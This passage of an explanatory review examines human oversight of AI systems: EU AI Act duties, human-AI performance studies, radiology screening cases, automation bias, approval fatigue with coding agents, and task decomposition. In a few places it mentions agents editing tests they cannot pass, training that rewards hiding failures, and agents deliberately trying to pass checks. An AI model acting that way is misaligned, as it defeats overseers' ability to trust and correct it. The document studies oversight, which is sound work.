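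The word "human" also covers people with different needs and different amounts of control. Suppose a recruiter uses AI to rank job applicants and can inspect every score, change the criteria and overrule the result. The system gives the recruiter a lot of control, but the applicants can't do any of these things and may not know that it exists. Even people in the same position can have different needs. Shneiderman would rather build a small dishwasher into an older person's dining table than have a robot clear the plates, because the person keeps doing something for themselves. Someone who can no longer lift a plate might be more independent with the robot.

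Defenders reply that the variety is normal for a young field that draws on many disciplines. Xu argues that the different approaches share a commitment to human needs, values and control, and describes human-centred AI as still evolving, not a fixed paradigm. He admits that most of the guidelines are abstract, that principles such as "ethical" and "responsible" AI overlap, and that some aims conflict, such as privacy and personalisation. He tries to bring some order to this with nine principles, and his principle on ethics covers affected people as well as users.

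This is a good defence of a research field, but it doesn't help a designer who has to choose between the aims. That designer needs to know whose control matters, what they should be able to control, and what result would count as failure. Gould and colleagues' goal for a shop terminal specified the clerk, the task and the time allowed. A similar goal for a coding agent might be that programmers still refuse nine out of ten dangerous commands after fifty approval requests. Anthropic's testers fell far short of that, refusing about one in twenty at that stage.

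## Can one person reliably oversee an AI system?

The European Union's AI Act requires effective oversight but sets no target, such as rejecting nine out of ten wrong outputs, that a company could use to check whether its oversight works. The Act leaves open whether one person, watching a machine that is usually right, can reliably catch its mistakes.

### What the law expects

Article 14 of the Act covers high-risk systems, such as AI that ranks job applicants or acts as a safety component in a lift. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system, has to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text from July 2026, lists what the overseers must be able to do:

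- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state.

These abilities are required only "as appropriate and proportionate". A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border control.

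These duties do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives 2 August 2026 as the original start date for many high-risk systems. A few days before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules. The stated reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market by the relevant start date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

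A provider could supply many of the abilities on the list with a good manual, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, but these would not guarantee that the overseer presses the button at the right moment.

### Green's objection

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that the evidence suggests people can't perform the required oversight. The policies therefore create a false sense of security, which helps agencies adopt faulty algorithms and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.

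Suppose a benefits office uses an algorithm to flag fraud, and an official has to review 200 flagged cases in an eight-hour day, which leaves less than two and a half minutes for each. If the algorithm wrongly stops someone's payments, the office can say that a trained official approved the decision. Green makes a similar point about time pressure in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), saying that overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review.

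Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide empirical evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would then review the case through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

The obvious reply is that people fail at oversight because their job is badly designed. Green concedes that better design may help, including interfaces that force people to think, but remains sceptical. The two sides are closer in practice than they sound, since anyone who believes good design can make oversight work should be happy to produce the evidence Green asks for.

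### When people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the best baseline. It combines 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Their measure, Hedges' *g*, is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

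People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). So on average, a company that cared only about the measured result should have used whichever was better instead of combining them.

The average hides a large difference. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for both:

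| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest this is because people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one can't tell when the AI has misjudged one either.

There is also a simple arithmetical reason why a better AI is harder to improve on. Suppose an overseer reviews 10,000 decisions, corrects half of the AI's errors and wrongly overrules 5% of its right answers:

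| AI's accuracy alone | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1,500 | 350 | 81.5% |
| 90% | 500 | 450 | 90.5% |
| 99% | 50 | 495 | 94.6% |

The overseer is equally skilled in each row and is ten times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. The review therefore raises accuracy only while the AI gives fewer than ten right answers for each wrong one, which means the AI's own accuracy must be below about 91%.

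But accuracy counts missed errors and needless interventions equally, while oversight is supposed to prevent harm. In the bottom row, the overseer prevents 50 errors but intervenes needlessly 495 times, which is worthwhile if an error does more than about ten times as much harm as a needless intervention. With a coding agent it easily could, since a deleted database may waste weeks, compared with a minute for a needless refusal. The experiments therefore show that adding a person to a good system has drawbacks, but not whether oversight is worth having.

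In over 95% of the combinations, the AI gave its answer and a person made the final decision. Combinations did worse on decision tasks (*g* = −0.27) than on tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19), though the latter figure comes from only 34 results and may be due to chance. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the job in advance. Their average was positive, but three is far too few to rely on.

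### Newer studies

The AI in most of those experiments was much weaker than today's. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on people who check AI systems, notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect when they looked only at studies from 2022–23. That could have been the start of an improvement.

So far, it doesn't look as if one person can. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). This time, results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The comparison with the better of the two rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself. The agents may also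 have made mistakes, which the team checked for only in small samples. The review includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it lags behind the models people now use.

Studies of human-AI "synergy" do not all make the same comparison. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people working with AI score 16 to 24 percentage points higher than people working alone. This does not contradict Vaccaro and colleagues, who also find that people do better with AI than without it. The paper's more useful finding for oversight is that skill at working with AI is only moderately related to skill at solving problems alone, so an organisation's best expert may not be the best person to oversee its AI.

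*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of doctors' use of AI, describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with access evidently made little use of what the model could do, whether because they distrusted it or didn't know how to prompt it. This was only one trial, and the model is now old.

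Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) offer the most hopeful reading in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that the typical study gave people about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Participants therefore had no way to learn when the AI was reliable.

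Only ten of the papers included feedback on results. When people got both feedback and the AI's explanations, the human-AI combination tended to outperform the better of the two working alone (*g* = 0.30), though this result is compatible with no gain. With explanations but no feedback, the combination did clearly worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.31). No study randomly assigned feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain these results. It is still plausible that feedback helps, which would be a problem for overseeing coding agents, because a programmer who approves a harmful command may not find out for days and may never connect the damage with the approval.

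### Screening for breast cancer

A large Swedish trial had a much better result than most of the laboratory experiments. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI support or the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

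The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Only examinations with a score of 10 went to two radiologists. The rest went to one, who could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas on the images. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, about 90% of examinations went to a single reader, and the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

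In the typical decision experiment, a person receives an answer and accepts or rejects it. The Swedish radiologists still read the images themselves, so they had real work to do and stayed in practice. The AI mainly moved the second reader from ordinary cases to suspicious ones. Vaccaro and colleagues think researchers should explore this kind of divided work.

The trial can't show which of the two jobs made the difference. It had no group in which the AI read alone, so it also can't show that radiologists with AI did better than either radiologists or AI alone. Nobody was supervising the AI in Article 14's sense when it sent a case to one reader instead of two.

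The 80.5% is the share of cancers that screening with AI caught. Researchers count a cancer as missed if it appears between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. With AI, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and missed 1.55, so it caught 6.4 out of 7.95. Without AI, it found 5.0 and missed 1.76. The difference in missed cancers was small enough to be chance, so most of the improvement comes from finding more cancers at screening. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet the AI group had roughly 1.2 more per 1,000. Unless that is chance, the AI helped to find some cancers that would have surfaced only after the trial ended, or that would never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

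Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, divided the work differently. As *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains, the AI read each examination independently and the radiologists couldn't see its result. A case with a high enough AI risk score went to a discussion even if no radiologist had flagged it. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that one radiologist plus the AI found 261 cancers, against 250 for two radiologists. Hiding the AI's result protects the first reading from automation bias, because the radiologist can't copy it.

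Results this clear are unusual in medicine, at least for outcomes that matter to patients. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most of them reported benefits, but usually on short-term measures of a single task.

### Automation bias

Automation bias can lead an overseer to accept a wrong answer, or to not look for a problem because the machine hasn't flagged one. Sánchez found studies of both mistakes, in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made an incorrect suggestion or missed a cancer.

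Wrong suggestions attributed to an AI system can sharply reduce even experienced radiologists' accuracy. In an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20% right and the most experienced about 45%.

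Under Article 14, overseers should "remain aware" of this tendency, but awareness may not do much to prevent it. Sánchez describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled doctors trained in AI literacy. He says the finding needs confirming because it comes from a single trial. If it holds up, a warning label or a training course would satisfy the wording of the law without fixing the problem.

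### Losing track and losing skill

Situation awareness, a person's grasp of what a system is doing and will do next, declines when people stop doing the work and only watch it. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues of experienced developers who supervise coding agents. The developers had become "cognitively distant from the code they must review", which made even simple faults hard to find and fix. They took shortcuts, such as relying on the agent's plan to predict what it would do, or assuming that code was correct because it passed its tests.

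Both shortcuts are sensible most of the time. They fail in the cases that need an overseer, such as when an agent can't make the code pass a test and edits the test instead. The study describes how developers behave but doesn't measure how much they know at a given moment. Researchers could measure that by stopping a session without warning and asking the developer what the agent has changed, what it is doing now and what it will do next.

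Loss of skill takes longer. Sánchez reports a study of doctors who had begun to use AI routinely in colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, they found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time before the change and 22.4% afterwards, a drop of about a fifth. In 1983, Bainbridge predicted this kind of decline for factory operators.

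The study compared two periods, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could account for some of the drop. Any loss of skill also has to be weighed against the AI's benefits. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, AI assistance raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. A patient whose doctor has working AI is probably better off, even if the doctor has become worse without it. The trade-off is less favourable for oversight, because an overseer needs unassisted skill to notice when the AI is wrong.

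### Overseeing an agent

AI agents make oversight harder. In the August 2026 position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues use the phrase "oversight degrades the overseer" to summarise their argument that current agents make people worse at overseeing them.

One cause of poor oversight is approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. The user of an agent is trying to get their own work done, and must also judge each action as an expert would, remember the plan and foresee side effects. Another cause is the amount to read, because an agent quickly produces reasoning, plans, messages to other programs and records of the tools it used, all in different places. The user may be unable to find out something as simple as why the agent chose a particular tool.

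In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers were less likely to refuse a dangerous command late in a session, which fits the claim about fatigue. The claim about lasting damage has weaker support, because much of the evidence comes from people who used AI for tasks such as writing essays, not from people whose job was to check an AI. Critics also say that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns pages for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent acts. That is a good reason to expect people to adapt more slowly, but it doesn't show that they won't adapt.

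They also describe a possible feedback loop through training:

1. A tired user approves an agent's plans without reading them properly.
2. The developer treats approval as a sign of success and uses it to train the next version.
3. Training favours whatever gets approved, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim.
4. Users find these even harder to examine critically, and approve more of them.

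This loop could arise without any developer intending it, if the developer measures approval but wants correct actions that someone has checked. Each step is plausible, and people are known to prefer models that agree with them, but Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a risk and report no agent in which it has happened. A developer could break it at the second step by independently checking a sample of approvals before training on them. The loop would also reward an agent for hiding its failures, which is a separate problem.

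The paper lists many possible supports for overseers. It reports no experiments of its own, so the evidence for them has to come from elsewhere:

| Support | How it would work | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | Overseers record their own view before they see the AI's | Tested on single decisions with AI advice |
| Planted errors | The organisation adds known mistakes and counts how many the overseer catches | Tested as a measurement by Anthropic; a proposal as a trigger for breaks or retraining |
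| Tracking refusals | Software looks for refusals that decline as the work goes on | Studied with medical alerts; a proposal for agents |
| Tracking questions | Software looks for overseers who stop asking for information when the stakes rise | New proposal |
| Tracking the agent's style | Software checks whether the agent's reports get easier to skim as the user tires | New proposal |
| Breaks and rotation | Overseers stop or change tasks before they tire | Drawn from research on fatigue; a proposal for agents |
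| Practice without AI | Overseers regularly do the underlying work themselves | A proposal for agents |

Planted errors seem the most useful of these, because they measure whether an overseer catches mistakes. They might also help overseers stay alert, which is hard when almost nothing goes wrong. The tracking methods are riskier. Mitchell and colleagues warn that they amount to workplace surveillance, and that people may change their behaviour to suit the measure. For example, an overseer who knows that software flags fast approvals can wait ten seconds and click "approve" without reading.

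Another recommendation is that overseers shouldn't benefit from the output they approve. A programmer working alone with a coding agent can't meet this condition, because they want the job finished.

### Deliberate friction

User-centred designers have spent forty years making systems smoother by removing steps, shortening delays and making the usual action easy. An approval button does this well. It reduces the gulf of execution, between wanting to approve a command and approving it, to one click. It doesn't reduce the gulf of evaluation, because understanding the command takes just as long as it did before. Since clicking is easier, people will tend to approve the command rather than spend a minute thinking about it.

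Cognitive forcing functions are a kind of friction, or deliberately added effort, that makes people think at the moment of decision. The best-known trial is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. Their 199 participants made decisions about food with the help of a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to decide first and could then revise their answer, had to wait for the suggestion, or saw it only if they asked.

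These three kinds of friction reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions, compared with showing only the suggestion and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't, though the second group may need the interruption more.

The experiment was short, and the participants had little at stake. It doesn't show what happens on the fiftieth interruption, when people may have learned to type anything to close the box. It also didn't involve an AI agent. A doctor can easily decide first by writing down a diagnosis, but it's much less clear what a programmer should write down before seeing a command they would never have thought of.

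Friction also takes time. If each of fifty requests comes with a question that takes 20 seconds to answer, the session gets almost 17 minutes longer, and many users would turn the feature off. If software clears the harmless commands and asks about only two, the questions add 40 seconds. The user then depends on the software to pick the right two, because they can't check commands they aren't shown.

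The conflict between friction and user-centred design depends partly on what designers measure. If they ask users how pleasant a system is, designs with more friction will score worse. Gould and Lewis wanted designers to measure how people actually performed, and a team that counts the dangerous commands people refuse could find that the more annoying design is better. But a company whose customers can switch to a smoother agent still has a strong reason to remove the friction, and the people a bad command would harm may not be its customers.

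## What changes when oversight is designed as a system?

When an overseer keeps missing errors, an organisation can try to make that person more attentive, or it can arrange the work so that other people and tools catch what the overseer misses. Arranging the work means deciding who can see each kind of error, how soon, and what they can do about it.

### The Dagstuhl framework

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a general plan for designing oversight as a system. The plan came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. The paper defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when necessary, with the aim of sufficiently reducing the risks of using it for a specific task. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has to choose and train its overseers, so a user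 who happens to notice a mistake doesn't count.

Under the definition, oversight works if it makes harm less likely or less severe. This test is stricter than Article 14's list of abilities because it depends on results.

The framework separates a task layer from an oversight layer. With a coding agent, the task layer includes the agent, the programmer, the job and the company's deadlines. The oversight layer includes the people who watch for problems, their tools, and the time and authority they have. People belong to layers by role, so a programmer who uses an agent and also approves its commands belongs to both.

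Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three kinds:

- Real-time oversight stops or corrects individual outputs before they do harm.
- Systemic oversight looks at many cases over time, and may lead to retraining the AI or changing how people work with it.
- Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. A hospital's compliance officer might use patient reports to require retraining, for example.

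The paper describes compliance monitoring as happening in real time, but its examples mostly rely on scheduled audits and incident reports. Compliance officers differ from the other overseers mainly in their authority to insist.

Gaube and colleagues also describe three increasingly demanding levels at which oversight can be effective. In handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person also has to notice bad outputs and decide whether to override them. In synergy, the person corrects the AI's errors but keeps its right answers, and at best the two do better together than either could alone.

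Handover is probably not always the easiest option, since the operators Bainbridge described needed more skill than usual when they took over. Not every organisation needs synergy, because preventing a few disasters can matter more than overall accuracy.

To monitor well, overseers need the right information, and they must notice it and interpret it correctly. These conditions are close to Seifert and Hutchins's conditions for catching errors. Gaube and colleagues add that, to intervene, an overseer must also have the authority, skill and willingness to act, as well as a feasible action to take. The agents in "Aligning AI Teams" that noticed a problem but left it alone failed at intervening.

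Groups of the co-authors tried the framework on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis by filling in a template for each. In the hiring case, writing down who was responsible for what revealed that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. That is useful to know, but the exercise doesn't show that organisations using the template have fewer accidents.

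The framework draws little on distributed cognition. Gaube and colleagues cite Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh once, in a list of sources on the limits of human cognition. They say the framework's wider layers, which run from staff up to government, echo safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's 1997 model for analysing accidents. Their cycle of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening comes from cybernetics, the study of systems that correct themselves using feedback. They also use signal detection theory, which deals with when uncertain evidence is strong enough to act on. The air traffic control example, with its paper flight strips and "cognitive artifacts", sounds much more like Hutchins, but it doesn't cite him.

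### Turning distributed cognition into a method

The template lists the roles an organisation should fill. It is less useful for finding out how information changes or gets lost as it passes between them. Distributed cognition is better suited to that, but its method, cognitive ethnography, is slow and depends heavily on the researcher's skill.

Dominic Furniss and Ann Blandford of University College London developed Distributed Cognition for Teamwork (DiCoT) in 2006 to make the theory easier to apply to small teams. As Berndt, Furniss and Blandford (2014) explain in *Learning Contextual Inquiry and Distributed Cognition*, an analyst observes and interviews people at work, then builds up to five models:

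- The information flow model shows how information moves between people and tools, and where it changes form.
- The artefact model shows how the design of a tool affects the work.
- The physical model shows how the layout of a room affects what people can see, hear and reach.
- The social model shows who knows what and who is responsible for what.
- The evolutionary model shows how the arrangement came about.

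Each model comes with a checklist of principles. For example, the analyst looks for hubs, where several sources of information meet, and for buffers, which hold back new information until somebody is ready for it. The checklist also covers each person's horizon of observation.

Berndt used DiCoT to study anaesthetists in a London hospital, where he watched 11 operations over about 40 hours. He began with Contextual Inquiry, a simpler method that DiCoT builds on, and thought the work was already highly optimised. Using DiCoT, he then found several weak points. For example, drug pumps on the same stand could hide one another, and when one of the two anaesthetists left the room, the other had nobody to double-check important actions.

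The evolutionary model also prevented a useless fix. One pump had an advanced mode that the anaesthetists rarely used, and the researchers first thought it needed better instructions. When Berndt traced how the equipment had arrived over the years, he found that the mode depended on monitoring technology the hospital didn't have.

Berndt had already spent weeks in the operating theatre before he used DiCoT, so that experience may explain some of his findings. He called learning the method "really cumbersome", and it took two weeks instead of one. The study didn't lead to any redesign, so it can't show that fixing the weak points would make operations safer. This limitation is common in the field. *A scoping review of distributed cognition in acute care* found 37 studies of clinical decisions, 30 of which used qualitative methods such as observation and interviews.

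Research that applies the theory to AI is at an earlier stage. In *Distributed Cognition and Human-AI Delegation in Knowledge Work*, S.G. and Lyytinen (2025) are observing radiologists who use AI diagnostic tools, using distributed cognition in general rather than DiCoT. They report that radiologists keep renegotiating their trust in the AI as they work. They think this reduces automation bias, but testing that would require a comparison of error rates, which observation alone doesn't provide. *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations* (2025) proposes research on teams whose members are in different places and so find it harder to share information.

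*From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on AI in emergency medical services, argues that distributed cognition doesn't fully explain how people keep up with a changing situation. DiCoT partly fills this gap, because its checklist includes situation awareness.

### A head scan, from scanner to treatment

Gaube and colleagues' medical case is an AI tool that checks head CT scans for bleeding inside the skull. The tool estimates the probability of bleeding, marks suspicious regions and moves suspicious scans up the radiologists' worklist. It may also draft the report. A radiologist signs the report, and an emergency doctor acts on it.

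The table follows the information in the way a DiCoT analyst would, and adds some ordinary hospital steps to the published case.

| Representation | Who can see it | What produces it | How someone could catch an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan images | Radiographer, radiologist, treating doctors | The scanner, from X-ray measurements | The radiographer sees that the patient moved, and repeats the scan |
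| AI score and marked regions | The radiologist, if the software displays them; safety staff, in the log | The AI, from the images | The radiologist compares the marks with the images |
| Place in the worklist | Radiologists on shift | Software, from the AI score | A doctor phones to ask why an urgent patient is still waiting |
| Radiologist's judgement | Only the radiologist | The radiologist, from the images and the patient's history | A colleague asks about it or gives a second opinion |
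| Written report | Radiologist, treating doctors, auditors | The radiologist, who writes it or edits the AI's draft | The treating doctor notices that it doesn't fit the symptoms |
| Phone call about an urgent finding | The two people on the line | The radiologist, from the report | The listener repeats the message back |
| Treatment order | The treating team | The doctor, from the report and an examination | A neurosurgeon looks at the images before operating |
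| Log of AI results and reports | Senior radiologist, safety officer | Software, from all the cases | Staff notice a pattern across many patients |

The treating doctor usually sees the report but not the AI score. If the radiologist signed the AI's draft without much thought, the report effectively gives only the AI's opinion, though it appears to include the radiologist's as well. A simple remedy would be for each report to state whether the radiologist read the images before seeing the AI's result.

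The log can reveal patterns of error that nobody would notice one patient at a time. *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies* compared a commercial tool with the original reports on 4,946 scans from 18 hospitals. Of the haemorrhages that the reports had missed, 85% occurred outside regular working hours. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* describes a tool that worked less well for patients with surgical implants, mainly because metal distorts the images.

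Once staff know about a pattern, the hospital could make changes that affect more than the next report, such as adding radiologists at night. In Gaube and colleagues' example, a committee can limit the AI to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead can suspend it and inform the vendor. None of this will happen if radiologists override the AI without telling anyone and the software doesn't record it.

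### Which checks are independent?

Two checks are independent if an error in one doesn't make the same error more likely in the other. Two ways of using the same AI tool illustrate why this matters.

In assisted reading, the radiologist can see the AI's marks while looking at the images. The radiologists surveyed in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* could work this way.

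In separate reading, the radiologist reports without seeing the AI's result. The AI then analyses the scans that the radiologist called clear, and a specialist reviews any disagreement. *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software for intracranial haemorrhage* used this procedure to search old scans for missed bleeding. A hospital could instead run the AI check straight after each report.

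| Check | Assisted reading | Separate reading |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist reads the images | Not independent of the AI | Independent of the AI |
| AI analyses the images | Independent, but the radiologist alone can dismiss it | Independent, and a specialist settles disagreements |
| Treating doctor compares the report with the patient | Partly independent, because the doctor has examined the patient | The same |
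| Senior radiologist audits the case | Independent only if they read the images before the report and the AI's result | The same |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 patients have bleeding. The AI misses 10% of them, and so does a radiologist working alone. In assisted reading, the radiologist misses 2% of the cases the AI marks, but relaxes when the AI marks nothing and misses 40% of those cases. In separate reading, assume the specialist accepts every correct flag.

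| Patients with bleeding | Missed in assisted reading | Missed in separate reading |
|---|---|---|
| 900 whom the AI finds | 18 | 0 |
| 100 whom the AI misses | 40 | 10 |
| Total | 58 | 10 |

Both arrangements are better than a radiologist alone, who would miss 100. Most of the difference between them arises because radiologists are falsely reassured when the AI marks nothing. If they stayed as careful as usual, assisted reading would miss 28.

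Hiding the AI's result stops the radiologist from copying it, but it doesn't make faint bleeding easier to see. If the radiologist and the AI tend to struggle with the same scans, such as blurred ones, the radiologist might still miss 30 of the 100 cases the AI misses, even when reading the scans alone.

The study of 4,946 scans allows a rough estimate of how many haemorrhages both the reports and the AI might have missed. Both identified 205 haemorrhages, the reports alone identified 33, and the AI alone identified 29. The published miss rates, 10.9% for the reports and 12.4% for the AI, are shares of these 267, so they leave out any haemorrhage that both missed. The AI missed about 14% of the haemorrhages in the reports. If it also missed 14% of those that weren't in the reports, about five patients had bleeding that neither found. The true number would be higher if the same scans were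 difficult for both.

Those five would be hidden among nearly 4,600 scans that both called clear. A senior radiologist who rechecked 500 of these at random would probably find one case or none. The hospital might learn more by following up patients who come back with worse symptoms, because that check doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the original images.

Separate reading needn't take much of the specialist's time. In the same study, the AI flagged roughly 120 scans that had been reported as clear, and 29 of these showed bleeding. The specialist would therefore review about four scans for each haemorrhage found, which seems worthwhile because a missed haemorrhage can be fatal.

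The bigger drawback is that a patient with obvious bleeding may wait longer for a first reading if the AI doesn't sort the worklist. The hospital could let the AI sort the list and hide only its marks, but the order would still reveal the AI's assessment. A radiologist who knows that suspicious scans come first may read the rest less carefully. To keep both the speed and the radiologist's independence, somebody else would have to hand out the scans without revealing their order.

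Assisted reading may still be a good choice. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Khoruzhaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists and AI together missed fewer clinically significant haemorrhages than either did alone. This is evidence against using one without the other, but it doesn't settle whether radiologists should see the AI's result before they report.

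### AI in the surroundings

AI can sort a worklist without addressing the user directly. In *Channels and Substrates*, Elmqvist, Ritsos and Butcher (2026) suggest designing more AI this way. They base their model of human-computer interaction explicitly on Hutchins's work. A substrate is a medium that can hold or carry information, such as paper, air or a screen. A channel is a property of that medium that carries the information, such as the height of a bar on a chart. A channel that works in one place may fail in another. For example, spoken commands are hard to pick up in a noisy factory and disturb colleagues in a shared control room.

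Elmqvist and colleagues object that designers tend to insert AI into people's work as an independent agent. They would rather "distribute agency into the environment through instruments and representations". The green arc on Boeing's map displays is an older example of this approach, since it does a calculation for both pilots. An image viewer for head scans might highlight differences between the left and right sides of the brain for everyone who opens the scan, instead of giving one radiologist a verdict.

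This proposal is speculative. Elmqvist and colleagues used their model to reanalyse seven published systems for exploring data, most of which use headsets or several devices. Elmqvist helped create at least three of the seven. They haven't yet used the model to design anything new, and their analysis doesn't test whether people work better, or catch more errors, when AI is part of their surroundings.

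AI built into the work environment could even be worse for oversight. Radiologists can disagree with an opinion labelled as the AI's, but they may not think of the order of an AI-sorted worklist as an opinion.

### Splitting a judgement into steps

AI-safety researchers want people to be able to oversee work that is too long or difficult to judge as a whole. In 2018, Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed splitting a hard question into smaller ones that people can answer, and training AI to imitate and extend this process. For example, "Is this code change safe?" might become "Which files does it alter?", "Does it delete anything?" and "Can we undo it?"

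*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this on 191 questions about which an AI model was especially unsure. The model split each question into subtasks, suggested answers, asked people for help where its confidence was below 80%, and then combined the answers. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, 18 on very difficult exam questions and 10 on factual questions that required searching. These gains are uncertain because each set contributed only about 15 to 30 questions.

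There was no gain on three sets of questions about detecting deception. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues think the model divided the task into subtasks about the topic of a conversation rather than about whether someone in it was being deceptive. People can answer every subtask correctly and still miss the deception if no subtask covers it.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, ran a much larger test in October, with 3,957 questions and 416 people. Groups of three were right 62.5% of the time without help and 64.5% with subtasks. But the groups with subtasks were much worse at catching the AI's mistakes. On questions that the AI got wrong when working alone, accuracy was 36.2% without help and 21.8% with subtasks. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't establish that the subtasks caused these differences.

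The way the AI presented the subtasks may explain the fall. It had already filled in 96% of the answers for one set of questions, so people mostly reviewed its work. This is another case of assisted reading, with the added problem that the AI also chose the questions.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out a further limit, which is that some subtasks will themselves be matters of judgement on which experts disagree. Splitting a task is still useful if people can judge each part more reliably than the whole, but nobody yet knows how often this is true of difficult AI safety research.

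The method resembles the way a navigation team divides up a position fix, but it seems to have developed separately. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues trace it to Christiano's work and related AI research, and don't mention Hutchins in that account. An important practical difference is that a ship's plotter can check the combined result by the size of the triangle on the chart. In these experiments, the AI that split the question also assembled the answer, and nothing like the triangle showed when the parts didn't fit.

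People's unaided answers could provide some of that check. In Shi and colleagues' data, unaided groups were right and Anthropic's Sonnet model was wrong on 12.7% of all the questions. Choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. But it is hard to know which to believe, and the automatic rules that Shi and colleagues tried did no better on average than the better of the two alone. Still, people's mistakes were less correlated with those of Sonnet or Google's Gemini (0.41) than the two models' mistakes were with each other (0.60). A person who answers before seeing the AI's suggestion may therefore be a more independent check than a second AI model.

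## Where do these approaches fall short for AI oversight?

The navigators Hutchins studied made many mistakes, but none deliberately. His theory largely leaves out motives, as activity theorists complained, though this omission did little harm on a Navy ship. Motives matter more with an AI agent, because a check that catches honest mistakes may not catch an agent that is trying to pass the check.

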